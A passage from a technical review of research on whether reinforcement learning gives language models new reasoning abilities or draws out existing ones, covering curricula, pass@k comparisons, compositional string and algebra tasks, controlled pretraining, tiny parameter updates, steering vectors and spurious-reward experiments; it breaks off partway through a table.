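Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tested several ways to train a model with RL when it initially earns no reward. The model receives a list of connections in a star-shaped graph and must write the path from the centre to a given endpoint. Their small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, never produced a correct path when the graph had ten branches of ten nodes each.

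Plain RL failed, and so did three methods designed for difficult tasks. The first rewards each reasoning step by how much it raises the chance of success, estimated by having the model continue from that point several times. None of these continuations succeeded, so every step received a value of zero. The second estimates progress with a separate, more capable model. This produced a usable signal on more than half of the steps, but the trained model's responses often degenerated into repeated characters. The third trains the model to succeed at least once in several attempts.

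The unmodified RL algorithm succeeded once Prakash and Buvanesh mixed the hard graphs with an equal number of graphs that had five branches of five nodes. Some easier graphs didn't help, because the model learned habits from them that don't work on the hard graphs. With two-branch graphs, it learned to check only two branches before answering, and with paths of only two nodes, it learned to look the answer up directly. A mixture of all the difficulties also worked, so the experimenter does not need to know in advance which problems will help.

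Another of their results suggests that most of this ability carried over from problems the starting model could sometimes solve. A model trained only on the graphs with five branches of five nodes solved about 65% of the hard graphs, which were not in its training data. Adding the hard graphs to the training raised this to about 85%. The gain on the hard graphs still counts as installation, relative to the number of samples drawn.

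Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues also saw learning spread from some problems to others. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on one of the nine obstacles during RL, yet its probability of switching to that tool there rose by 93 percentage points. It had learned the general rule from its successes on the other obstacles.

In DELTA, too, a curriculum could replace partial credit, but only if it resembled the target task. Sun and colleagues first trained the model on basic Manufactoria puzzles and then on one of two intermediate families of similar difficulty. The model mastered the target task after practising recognising patterns on the tape, but not after practising comparing binary numbers. A failed curriculum may therefore mean only that the experimenter chose the wrong intermediate problems.

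*POPE* (2026) reports that as RL begins to solve some easy problems, the model can become worse at hard ones. Its method starts some rollouts with the opening of a human-written solution and lets the model continue from there. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) uses a similar method, and the improvement transfers to the original problems without the opening. The training never directly rewards the model for writing the borrowed text, but the text brings it to a point that it might never have reached by itself. If people wrote the solutions, we cannot credit the gain to the reward alone. If the starting model wrote them during an earlier, larger search, it could already solve those problems.

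Partial credit provides less information than a written solution but more than the strict reward, because it distinguishes failed programs by how many tests they pass. DELTA's training therefore started above zero on the first reward it used. A factory that rejects every robot can earn partial credit without detecting any sequence, because it passes all the tests in which rejection is correct. This loophole may help explain why the score levelled off. The experiment shows that RL with this extra feedback can take a model from no observed successes to near-perfect accuracy, but it does not show that a strict reward could have done so from the original starting model.

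### Was the missing ability really new?

Sun and colleagues argue that the puzzles need different strategies from ordinary programming, but this is doubtful for the main task. A standard way to find a sequence in a text is a finite-state machine, which tracks how much of the sequence it has matched so far. The starting model had already been instruction-tuned, and it could have learned this method during that stage or before it.

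Two published responses, one from before RL and one from after, support this suspicion. Both try to detect blue-red-red-red. The earlier response already contains a plan for a finite-state machine with the right sequence of states, but its program breaks the rules of the language by not declaring any of these states as pullers. The program also rejects the robot at the first mismatch instead of continuing to search the tape. The later response uses the same method, but declares its pullers and resumes the search after a mismatch.

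One pair of responses is not much evidence, but here RL seems to have taught the model to carry out a familiar method correctly in an unfamiliar language. That is a real gain, and may also be a new combination of old skills. To find out how much the starting model lacked, an experimenter could show it several correct programs for other puzzles and sample it again. Adding the missing declarations automatically would show how many programs failed only because of their syntax.

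A strict answer format, like a poor prompt, can hide an ability. *Hints, Critics, and Teachers* (2026) reports that Qwen2-VL-2B-Instruct, a small model that reads images and text, scored 3.5% on a set of mathematics problems when the reward required a fixed answer format. The same outputs scored 43.4% when the experimenters graded them by meaning. If they had used the strict score to select "hard" problems, they would have included many that the model could already solve, and RL could then have produced a large gain by teaching the format.

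### Long training and the "invisible leash"

Mingjie Liu and colleagues (2025) claim that RL can extend what a model can do if training continues long enough. Their method, ProRL, trains DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with a version of GRPO. It keeps a KL penalty but periodically resets the reference model, so the penalty does not permanently tie the model to its starting point. Much of the evidence for their claim comes from Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically generated puzzles. The starting model does poorly on some of these puzzles.

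Wu and colleagues argue that RL is on an "invisible leash", meaning that it rarely produces solutions that the starting model could not already sample. They compared ProRL's model with its starting model on 3,404 questions, with 8,192 attempts at each mathematics question and 1,024 or 2,048 at each of the others. The second version of ProRL's model solved 48 questions that the starting model had missed, and missed 175 that the starting model had solved. For the first version, the figures were 36 and 163, even though RL had raised its average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from 54.5% to 65.4%.

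Wu and colleagues prove that if RL only shifted probability towards correct answers, as in the idealised formula, the expected pass@k could not fall at any k. Something in actual training must therefore cause these losses, such as the neglect of rare correct solutions. The leash is a pattern in current results, and a better training method might avoid it.

The ratio of 175 losses to 48 gains also exaggerates the imbalance, because the starting model had solved about three times as many questions as it had missed. ProRL's model solved 5.7% of the 841 questions that the starting model had missed, and missed 6.8% of the 2,563 that it had solved. Chance accounts for some of the changes in both directions. If two identical models each had a one in 8,192 chance of solving a question on each attempt, and each made 8,192 attempts, there would be a 46% chance that exactly one of them solved it.

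More important, these totals leave out the Reasoning Gym puzzles, where ProRL's claim is strongest. Wu and colleagues report those separately. The starting model caught up with or overtook ProRL's model on most of them, but on three it was still behind at the largest number of attempts. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of questions solved by the starting model, then by ProRL's model.

| Puzzle | 1 attempt | 64 attempts | 2,048 attempts | Most attempts tested |
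|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colouring a graph of 20 nodes | 0.0 / 88.1 | 18.7 / 100 | 76.2 / 100 | 90.1 / 100 (4,096) |
| arc_1d, transforming rows of digits | 1.0 / 4.0 | 29.5 / 52.6 | 57.0 / 68.0 | 57.0 / 68.0 (2,048) |
| boxnet, planning how to move boxes | 2.4 / 9.7 | 14.8 / 28.3 | 28.9 / 43.7 | 34.5 / 49.2 (16,384) |

On graph colouring, as on the "dice" task, the starting model solved no questions when given one attempt at each, but solved most of them when given thousands. RL had therefore mainly increased how often the model found solutions that it could already find on rare attempts.

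The boxnet result is better evidence that RL can install something new. ProRL's lead was about 7 points with one attempt and between 10 and 15 points at every larger number tested, including almost 15 points with 16,384 attempts. Practice with the format might explain some of this lead, because boxnet answers have to follow a precise data structure that ProRL's model had seen in training. But the lead remained after Wu and colleagues clarified the instructions and repaired common formatting errors before scoring. They suggest that RL may have made the model better at combining steps it could already perform separately.

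DELTA and the leash results are compatible because the training was very different. Sun and colleagues trained the model on hundreds of variants of a single puzzle it initially could not solve, with a reward that helped it get started. They argue that in a large mixed training set, a model sees each very hard problem too rarely to get through the long flat phase, and that an average over the whole benchmark hides the few cases in which it does. They recommend tracking the initially unsolved problems separately throughout training.

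## What happens when experimenters control what the model knew before RL?

Nobody can list everything that an ordinary language model learned in pretraining. When RL improves such a model, the model may already have had the ability, perhaps from a few documents that no one has examined. DELTA's invented language reduces this problem, but the starting model may still have learned the methods that the puzzles require. Some experimenters therefore choose which skills a model learns before RL, so that they can check whether RL adds the missing ones.

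Experimenters can teach invented operations to an existing model. Such a model can handle interesting tasks, but they still don't know the extent of its general knowledge. They can instead pretrain a model from scratch on a known collection of texts, which gives them nearly complete control but in practice limits the experiment to small models and narrow tasks.

### Teaching the parts and withholding the combination

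Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 25 functions that transform strings. The functions have meaningless names, so the model can't guess what they do. For example, func_15 puts quotation marks around every character, and func_16 removes repeated neighbouring characters. The training has two stages:

1. The model sees the definition of a single function and works out its output step by step. The experimenters keep the correct solutions, delete the definitions from the prompts, and train the model on what remains. The model then has to know what func_16 does from its name alone.
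2. The experimenters divide the functions into two groups. The model practises with GRPO on problems built from one group, without definitions, and earns a reward only for the correct final string. The test problems use the other group.

A Level 2 problem requires the model to apply one function to the output of another, and a Level 3 problem nests three functions. The model has learned each function in the test problems individually but has never been trained to combine them.

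RL on single functions did not teach the model to combine them. Accuracy reached about 90% at Level 1 but stayed below 25% at Level 2 and near zero from Level 3 up. RL on Level 2 problems had a much larger effect, even on deeper problems than the model had practised. Accuracy rose from 5% to about 30% at Level 3 and from 1% to 15% at Level 4.

Yuan and colleagues also trained the same starting model on the same Level 2 problems by rejection fine-tuning, in which the model imitates its own correct solutions. After several rounds, it solved 15% of the Level 2 test problems, compared with 64% after RL. It never solved more than 2.6% at Level 3. If RL had only made the starting model's correct solutions more frequent, imitating those solutions should have produced results closer to RL's. But the comparison does not isolate the cause, because RL also lowers the probability of wrong answers, while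 rejection fine-tuning discards them.

With more samples, the starting model caught up with the RL model at Levels 1 and 2, but at Level 5 the RL model's lead grew from 4 points with one sample to about 25 points with 1,024. This differs from what Yue and colleagues found on mathematics benchmarks. Reweighting could also produce a growing lead, as Zhai and colleagues concluded for their search agents. Still, the result shows that the starting model could not find many of the Level 5 solutions within 1,024 samples, which counts as installation relative to that budget.

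The types of errors changed too. Before RL, more than half of the model's responses to Level 3 problems ignored the nesting, and more than a third misread it. After RL on Level 2 problems, no responses ignored the nesting, and most of the remaining failures were mistakes in applying a single function.

These errors also suggest that RL may have merely removed a habit taught by the first training stage. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had almost certainly seen many nested function calls in ordinary code, but the first stage contained only single calls and may have taught the model to treat every problem as a single call. An experimenter could check this by giving nested problems, with definitions in the prompt, to both the original model and the model after the first stage. If only the original model solved them, the first stage would have caused the difficulty.

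The same doubt applies to the transfer from string problems to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A model that had learned the basics of both tasks solved 17% of Countdown problems with three numbers. RL on string problems that included Level 2 raised this to 35%, without any RL on Countdown. RL on single string functions raised it only to about 20%, and a model that had never learned the basics of Countdown failed completely. RL may have taught a general way of combining skills, or it may have removed a habit that the first stage had created in both tasks.

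Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) avoid this uncertainty in *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* by pretraining their own model on chains of simple rules for rewriting symbols. After RL with a reward for the final answer, the model solved new problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with far more samples. Rejection fine-tuning improved the model early on but then levelled off, so the contrast that Yuan and colleagues found does not depend on Llama's hidden knowledge. However, the pretraining had already given the model some experience of applying one rule after another.

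### When the combination never occurs

Qu used a simpler task to find out when RL can learn a combination. The task uses two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds three to the first digit, wrapping from 9 to 0. Applying F and then G to 12345 gives 23451 and then 53451. Each problem uses two to four operations, including both F and G, and the model earns the reward only if every intermediate string is correct.

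Qu prepared each of three small models in six ways and tested them on 150 new problems, with 64 samples per problem. Qu then gave all of them the same GRPO training, repeated with three random seeds. The table shows single-attempt accuracy (%) before and after RL. "Combinations" are solved examples that mix F and G.

| Training before RL | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
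| F only | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F only, then 100 combinations | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F only, then 300 combinations | 0.3 → 17.2 | 0.1 → 23.4 | 0.5 → 39.9 |
| F and G separately | 0 → 0 | 0 → 47.6 | 0 → 0 |
| F and G, then 100 combinations | 6.4 → 45.2 | 54.8 → 97.9 | 4.6 → 31.1 |
| F and G, then 300 combinations | 75.1 → 98.8 | 96.0 → 98.9 | 19.2 → 86.8 |

When a model had never seen G, RL achieved nothing. For the two Qwen models, mastering both operations separately was not enough either.

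Gemma, which rose to 48%, had its rare early successes on 6 of the 2,000 training prompts. If each of those prompts had one success in 64 samples, the success rate was about one in 21,000. A model with that rate would fail all 9,600 attempts on the test problems 64% of the time, so the test could easily have missed an ability that RL later reinforced. Counting the Qwen models' early successes in the same way would show whether they failed because they had none or for some other reason.

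The table also shows that examples of combinations are more useful to models that have practiced each operation separately. With 100 combinations, the models that had learned only F still solved none of the problems after RL, while those that had learned both operations solved between 31% and 98%. With 300, the ranges were 17–40% and 87–99%, respectively. Most of the gain came from RL when the examples had taught the models to solve the problems only occasionally. Gemma already solved 96% of the problems after 300 combinations, so RL could add little.

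Yuan and colleagues' results fit this pattern. Their starting model could solve many Level 2 problems given enough samples, so RL on Level 2 had successes to reward from the start. What the model learned carried over to deeper problems that it had almost never solved before RL.

### Measuring the parts in advance

Qu proposes a protocol for predicting what RL will do to a given model on a given task. The experimenter makes all the measurements before RL, so that the outcome can't influence them:

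1. Obtain correct solutions from people, a program or a stronger model, and divide each one into steps.
2. Sample the starting model many times on the whole problem, and check some of its successes for valid reasoning.
3. Test each step separately. The prompt supplies the intermediate result and names the operation, so the model only has to carry it out. The lowest accuracy among the steps is the model's primitive coverage.
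4. Give the model the first t steps of a correct solution, and measure how often it completes the rest. Plotting this rate, H(t), against t gives the handoff curve.

If a model already finds whole solutions within the sampling budget, RL should mainly make its successes more reliable. Qu calls this the amplification regime. If the model can carry out every step but almost never finds a whole solution, the task is composition-limited, and the model may need examples that combine the steps or rewards for partial progress. If the model also can't carry out some of the steps, the task is acquisition-limited, and the model should learn those steps first. Qu sets no fixed thresholds between these regimes, because the number of successes RL needs depends on how many rollouts it draws.

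The difference H(t) − H(0) measures how much a partial solution helps. Qu reads a large difference as consistent with difficulty combining steps, but it can also arise because fewer steps remain. Suppose a problem has five steps and the model gets each one right 80% of the time, independently of the others. It then completes the whole solution 33% of the time, and 64% of the time when given the first three steps, even though it has no special difficulty combining them. An experimenter should compare H(t) with the product of the separate accuracies for the remaining steps. If H(t) is much lower than that product, errors on individual steps alone do not explain the failure.

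Yuan and colleagues' figures show such a shortfall. After RL on single functions, the model applied one function correctly about 90% of the time. If the steps were independent, its accuracy at Level 2 would be about 81%, but it was below 25%.

The skill tests can also mislead. In Qu's experiment, models trained on G only inside 300 combinations scored almost zero when asked to apply G alone, yet they used it correctly in some complete solutions. The isolated test would therefore have wrongly suggested that they lacked the operation. Qu lists several possible causes, such as an unsuitable prompt, a solution that uses different steps, or a memorised answer, and recommends reading the successful outputs to find out which applies. Qu also concedes that the experiment does not show that primitive coverage improves predictions beyond those based on the success rate on whole problems.

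### More reliable steps

RL can also make long problems solvable just by improving the individual steps. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, give the example of a problem with five independent steps. If the model gets each step right 30% of the time, it solves the whole problem 0.3⁵ of the time, or 0.24%. If RL raises each step to 70%, the success rate becomes 0.7⁵, or 17%. The model now sometimes solves a problem it almost never solved before, although RL only made it more reliable at steps it could already do.

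They tested this with four unfamiliar algebraic systems. In one, each element consists of three letters, and combining two elements means adding the alphabet positions of their corresponding letters, counting from A = 0 and starting again after Z. Combining A, C, Z with B, B, C gives B, D, B. They trained six models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on single operations with GRPO, then tested them on problems with two to five operations.

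After RL, the models solved 22.6% of the test problems that the starting models had failed in all 128 attempts, counting a problem as solved if at least one of eight attempts succeeded. The average success rate on these newly solved problems was about 60%. The product of the step accuracies correlated strongly with accuracy on whole problems, with coefficients from 0.69 to 0.96. However, the Llama and Gemma models became worse at some single operations they had previously performed well.

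Wang, Li and colleagues treat 128 failed attempts as evidence that the starting model lacked the ability. But a model with the 0.24% success rate from their own example would fail all 128 attempts 73% of the time, and would succeed at least once in 1,024 attempts 92% of the time. Raising the budget from 128 to 1,024 attempts would therefore change the classification of the same gain from installation to elicitation.

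Training on single steps was enough here, but not for Yuan and colleagues' string functions. *OMEGA* (2025) also found that after RL on separate mathematical skills, models did well on each skill, often scoring above 69%, but problems that combined two skills remained difficult in almost all cases. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on combined tasks also improves the single skills, but training on single skills may not help with combined tasks.

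The difference may come from how each task combines steps. In the algebra problems, the model only has to apply the same operation again to the latest result. In a mathematics problem that needs two different skills, the model also has to work out how they fit together. Making each step more reliable helps when the model already knows how to connect the steps.

### Choosing among methods the model has seen

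If experimenters know the pretraining data, they can also trace the form of an answer back to its source. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 150 million and 1 billion parameters on mathematical documents and several collections of solved problems. The solutions in TinyGSM are short programs in a recognisable style, those in OpenMathInstruct1 use code in a different style, and those in OpenMathInstruct2 are written in words. The models were then trained on grade-school problems from GSM8K, in most runs with PPO, an RL algorithm older than GRPO.

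RL quickly made each model write almost all its answers in one of these styles. A 150-million-parameter model pretrained on all three collections switched to TinyGSM's style during its first pass through the RL problems, which was also when its accuracy rose most. By the end of the run, majority-vote accuracy over 64 answers had risen by about five points, and pass@64 had fallen slightly.

RL did not always favour the most common style or the most accurate one. Before RL, one model wrote 62% of its answers in OpenMathInstruct1's style and 28% in TinyGSM's, and RL moved it to TinyGSM's. When Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining, the initial shares were similar, but RL moved the model to OpenMathInstruct1's style. Accuracy dropped because TinyGSM-style answers had been more accurate from the start.

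These results support elicitation, but the labels describe only an answer's style. If a model had learned a new line of reasoning from RL and written it as a TinyGSM-style program, it would still have counted as a TinyGSM answer. Switching styles also doesn't explain the whole gain, since RL improved a model that Zhao and colleagues had pretrained on TinyGSM alone.

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, controlled the method of reasoning. Their problems use arithmetic modulo 11, with arbitrary symbols in place of the numbers. Half of the problems give a starting number and a list of operations and ask for the result, which suits a forward method that follows the operations in order. The other half give the result and ask for the starting number, which suits a backward method that starts from the last operation.

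Researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on solutions that used the forward method, the backward method or a random mixture of both. All three versions solved about 80% of problems with two to five operations. The researchers then trained each version with RL on problems with six to nine operations. The forward-only model levelled off at about 60% and the backward-only model at about 50%. Neither improved on the problems that its method did not suit, or essentially not at all. The model that had learned both methods exceeded 95%, mainly because it learned which method to use for each problem.

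In these runs, RL changed which methods the models used and made those methods more reliable, but the models never produced the method that the experimenters had withheld. This is fairly direct evidence that RL has difficulty producing new strategies, though the runs lasted only 500 to 1,000 steps. The poorly suited method also earned some reward, so the models could make progress without discovering a better one.

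### How much pretraining is enough?

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, controlled the difficulty and subject matter of the pretraining data. They pretrained models with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of artificial word problems requiring two to ten arithmetic operations. A program checked every step of each solution as well as the final answer, so lucky guesses did not count.

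On problems with two to ten operations, RL raised single-attempt accuracy but not pass@128. The pretrained model's pass@128 was already close to its maximum, so this result does not show that RL can only elicit what a model already had. On longer problems, the effect depended on which problems the model practised. RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the model sometimes solved within 128 attempts, raised pass@128 by up to 42 points. The improvement extended to problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the pretrained model had almost never solved.

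Zhang, Neubig and Yue call problems that the model finds hard but can occasionally solve its "edge of competence". They argue that where this edge lies explains why findings about RL conflict. Studies on familiar mathematics find no gain at large k because the starting model can already solve most of the problems, while studies on unfamiliar tasks find gains if the training problems are neither too easy nor too hard.

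In another experiment, the researchers varied how often a particular setting, such as a school instead of a zoo, appeared in the pretraining data. Pretraining included long problems in the familiar setting but only two-operation problems in the rare one. RL then used problems of all lengths in both settings. When the short problems from the rare setting made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, RL failed to transfer the model's skill to that setting. At 1%, the skill transferred, even to problems with 20 operations, because the model had already learned long calculations in one setting and the basic vocabulary of the other, and RL taught it to use them together.

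Zhang, Neubig and Yue also divided a fixed amount of computation between RL and mid-training on written solutions, using problems of 11 to 14 operations for both. Mostly mid-training with a little RL gave the best single-attempt accuracy on those problems. On problems with 15 to 20 operations, a larger share of RL worked better, and mid-training followed by RL beat RL alone by 10.8 points. On this evidence, training on written solutions makes a set of problems solvable for the model, and RL then extends the skill to problems outside that set.

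In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) asked how early in pretraining RL begins to work. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and applied RL to checkpoints saved along the way. After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, RL raised accuracy on GSM8K from about 2% to about 18%. Results from the earliest checkpoints were unreliable. Accuracy did not improve at all with some random seeds, and the reported scores come from the runs where it did.

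The apparent effect of RL also depended on whether the model had been fine-tuned first. When Bansal and colleagues applied RL directly to a pretrained checkpoint, both pass@1 and pass@32 rose. When they first fine-tuned the checkpoint on a written solution to each training problem, the fine-tuning raised pass@32, and RL then lowered it slightly. They conclude that RL expands what a pretrained model can do, and that the sharpening found by Yue and colleagues results from fine-tuning the model before RL.

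The measurements do not support such a strong conclusion. If a model solves each problem in 2% of its attempts, its pass@32 is 48%, and raising that rate to 18% brings pass@32 to almost 100%. Reweighting alone can therefore raise pass@32 greatly. Earlier fine-tuning also cannot explain every case of sharpening, since Yue and colleagues started their mathematics runs from pretrained models.

Bansal and colleagues tested how model size and extra pretraining data affect the gain from RL on the harder MATH problems. A model four times as large as the original scored higher before and after RL, but gained no more from RL. Training a model of the original size on 10 billion extra tokens, mostly about mathematics and reasoning, increased the gain substantially. This agrees with Zhang, Neubig and Yue's finding that RL depends on what the model has already learned about the task.

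### Is a new combination a new ability?

Yuan and colleagues define a new skill as a reasoning strategy that solves previously unsolvable problems by systematically combining existing abilities. They draw on a theory from psychology that people acquire skills the same way. If such combinations didn't count as new, hardly anything that people or models learn would, because nearly every advanced ability consists of simpler ones. For example, a mathematician proves a new theorem with familiar rules of inference, and a programmer writes new software with existing instructions.

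Krishnamurthy and colleagues, by contrast, regard combining steps as one way of improving a strategy the model already has, and conclude that RL refines existing behaviour without adding an entirely new kind. On this view, pretraining supplies both the individual operations and the general idea of applying them in sequence, and RL makes the model do so reliably. Wang, Li and colleagues accept both descriptions, arguing that RL amplifies the steps but creates the ability to solve the whole task.

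Part of this disagreement is about words. A definition based on a sampling budget avoids that part because it doesn't depend on what a behaviour is made of. Experiments can settle whether more accurate steps explain the gain. If accuracy on whole problems rises in line with the product of the step accuracies, RL has mainly made the steps more reliable. If it rises much more than that, the model has also learned how to connect the steps.

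Longer problems make this comparison harder. Park, Kaur and Arora point out in *How does RL induce skill composition?* that experiments often confuse combining skills in new ways with handling longer problems, so they track success separately for each structure of a Countdown solution. Yuan and colleagues' Level 3 problems differ from Level 2 mainly in length, so success on them is better evidence that the model can keep applying functions than that it can invent new arrangements. A model can also be less accurate on a step when that step is part of a longer problem. For example, func_15 puts two quotation marks around every character, so the next function has to process a string three times as long.

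Knowing which steps a model can do, and whether it can combine them, is more useful for predicting what RL will bring out than deciding whether to call the result elicited or new. A tester who samples the starting model only on complete tasks may find no successes and conclude that RL can't teach those tasks. Testing the steps as well would show that the model can already do them, and that a few examples or some easier problems might be enough for RL to combine them.

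### From small tasks to large models

These experiments use tasks with a short list of known operations and a program that can check the answer. Mathematical proofs and large software projects can usually be divided into steps in many ways, and some of the skills they require, such as noticing which theorem is relevant, are hard to test separately. Yuan and colleagues and Qu both name this as a limitation of their work.

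The thresholds of 300 examples in Qu's study and 1% of pretraining data in Zhang, Neubig and Yue's are also specific to the tasks and models tested, and there is no reason to expect the same numbers elsewhere. Identical preparation had different effects on Qu's three models. In *Echo Chamber*, RL favoured solutions in words in the 1-billion-parameter model but short programs in the 150-million-parameter model, although both were pretrained on the same data. If that difference in size can change which behaviour RL favours, results from small models may not carry over to models hundreds of times larger.

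The general dependence on earlier learning is more likely to carry over to large models, because RL relies on the model sometimes succeeding, and a model succeeds more easily when it already has the parts of a solution. Large models have learned many more parts than the small ones in these experiments, and have probably seen many of them combined. Both elicitation and new combinations may therefore be easier for them, but it is also harder to prove that a particular combination was absent before RL.

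A practical next step would be to apply the same control to larger models with public training data. An experimenter could remove all examples of one combination from the data for a late pretraining stage, keep the examples of its parts, and rerun that stage. Comparing the effect of RL on models trained with and without the removed examples would show how much the gain depends on earlier training on the combination.

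## How little training information is enough to produce the gain?

Controlling what a model learns before RL is expensive, so experiments can instead leave the starting model alone and limit what RL can add to it. They can let training change only a few parameters, or replace the reward with one that carries no information about which answers are correct. If most of the gain remains, training supplied very little of the content behind it, so nearly all of that content must have been in the starting model.

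Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, give this argument a precise form. They define the complexity of a task T, for a given model, as the length of the shortest program that reaches a score of at least δ when it has access to the model's weights θ:

C(T, δ | θ) = min { length of P : score of P with access to θ ≥ δ }

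Nobody can compute the minimum information a model needs to reach a given score, but the size of any program that gets it there is an upper limit. The program may contain a prompt, training examples or changes to the weights, so all three can be compared by size. With the open models SmolLM3 and Olmo 3, a program of 151 kilobytes was enough for strong results on some tasks.

### Thirteen trained numbers

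Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, used far smaller updates. The usual way to train a model cheaply is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each weight matrix W and learns a correction made of two thin matrices. Even the smallest LoRA for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model has about three million trainable numbers. Their method, TinyLoRA, builds the correction mostly from fixed parts:

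1. Decompose each frozen matrix W into its singular directions and keep the two strongest. This gives the fixed matrices U, Σ and V.
2. Draw random 2 × 2 matrices P₁ to P_u, and freeze them as well.
3. Train only the coefficients v₁ to v_u in W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + v_uP_u)Vᵀ.
4. Use the same coefficients for many matrices, which reduces the total further.

GRPO raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76% to 91% on GSM8K by training only 13 numbers of 16 bits each (26 bytes in total). Training 120 numbers raised it to 95%, and training just one added about four points. The size of the 13-number gain is uncertain, because elsewhere in the same paper the same model starts at 88.2% and reaches 91.8% with 13 numbers, a gain of 3.6 points. The higher starting score comes from the SimpleRL team's evaluation, so different prompts or scoring may explain why the starting scores differ.

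Harder benchmarks leave more room for improvement. The table gives average accuracy (%) over six mathematics benchmarks, with the recovery rate in brackets.

| Trained numbers | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 40.3 | 37.2 |
| 13 (7B) or 16 (3B) | 37.1 (29%) | 50.1 (66%) | not reported |
| 196 (7B) or 252 (3B) | 45.0 (80%) | 53.2 (87%) | 43.7 (29%) |
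| 392 (7B) or 504 (3B) | 46.1 (88%) | 54.4 (95%) | 52.8 (70%) |
| About 100,000 | 46.9 (93%) | 54.6 (96%) | 55.0 (80%) |
| All | 48.0 | 55.2 | 59.5 |

Morris and colleagues summarise these results as recovering 90% of the gain with 1,000 times fewer parameters. In the last column, however, small updates recovered less of the gain for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had no instruction tuning and which full RL improved most. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had been through RL before this experiment, as Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *Spurious Rewards*. The result with 13 numbers therefore shows how little it took to improve a nearly finished model, but not how much its earlier training had added. Vergara-Browne and colleagues similarly found that pretrained checkpoints needed programs of megabytes to gigabytes to reach their best scores, while post-trained checkpoints reached the same scores with programs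 several orders of magnitude shorter.

Supervised training on written solutions did much worse than RL with such small updates. It reached 83% on GSM8K when the update had 13 numbers and 84% when it had 120, and it needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match RL. Morris and colleagues suggest that supervised training uses capacity on wording, because it pushes the model to reproduce every token of a solution, relevant or not. A binary reward carries at most one bit per rollout, all of it about correctness. Their RL run on GSM8K used 7,500 problems, four rollouts per problem and three passes, so the rewards carried at most 90,000 bits, or about 11 kilobytes.

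This difference does not show that supervised training installs new abilities while RL elicits existing ones. Li and Liu argue that neither method automatically installs or elicits. Solutions written by someone else also differ from the model's own in style as well as content, so supervised training on the model's own correct solutions would be a fairer comparison.

Larger models needed fewer trained parameters to come within 5% of the performance of full training. This fits the idea that reinforcement learning elicits what a model already has, since larger models have more stored knowledge to draw on. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models. Morris and colleagues note that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining.

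### One vector at one layer

Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, restricted the update to a steering vector, a fixed direction added to a model's internal activations. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the vector has 3,584 numbers. They started it at zero, added it to the output of one layer, and trained it with RL on the starting model itself, keeping all the original weights frozen. This differs from extracting a steering vector from a finished reasoning model and using it to guide the base model.

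This restriction is informative regardless of how many bits the vector holds, because the same vector goes in at every token of every problem and so can't carry anything specific to one problem. The frozen network has to do all the problem-specific computation.

The table gives average accuracy (%) on six mathematics benchmarks. The trained models sampled at temperature 1.

| Model | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
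|---|---|---|
| Starting model, temperature 1 | 14.3 | 11.7 |
| Starting model, always the top token | 24.8 (36%) | 21.5 (67%) |
| One vector at a middle or early layer | 40.1 (87%) | 24.7 (88%) |
| One vector at every layer | 42.9 (97%) | 25.8 (96%) |
| All parameters trained | 43.8 | 26.4 |

Always choosing the starting model's most likely token recovers a large part of the gain without any training, so the vectors work partly by making the output less random. When the gain is measured from that higher baseline, the single vector recovers 81% of it for Qwen and 65% for Llama.

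A vector at the last layer recovers about half of Qwen's gain, mostly by making the response more likely to begin with "To". Adding "To" to the end of the prompt raised the starting model's accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three-quarters of the last-layer vector's gain. This agrees with the results on two-token openings. Vectors at earlier layers do more, and Sinii and colleagues have not fully explained how.

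They also moved vectors between related models, this time using one vector at every layer. Vectors trained on Qwen2.5-7B gave its Instruct version 55% of the gain that the Instruct version got from its own vectors, and the same transfer for Llama-3.1-8B gave 74%. The Instruct models never went through the RL run that produced the vectors, so the directions probably had a similar function in both models because of their shared pretraining. But vectors from Qwen2.5-Math-7B made Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct worse.

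### Rewards as placebos

RL researchers can compare an informative reward with an uninformative one, much as a drug trial compares a treatment with a placebo. Shao and colleagues trained ten models with GRPO on the same problems and with the same settings, changing only the reward. Qwen2.5-Math-7B started at 49.4% on MATH500 and gained as follows.

| What earned the reward | Gain in points | Share of the gain from correct answers |
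|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 | 100% |
| The starting model's most common answer in 64 samples | 27.1 | 93% |
| A common wrong answer | 24.1 | 83% |
| A coin flip | 21.4 | 74% |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 | 47% |

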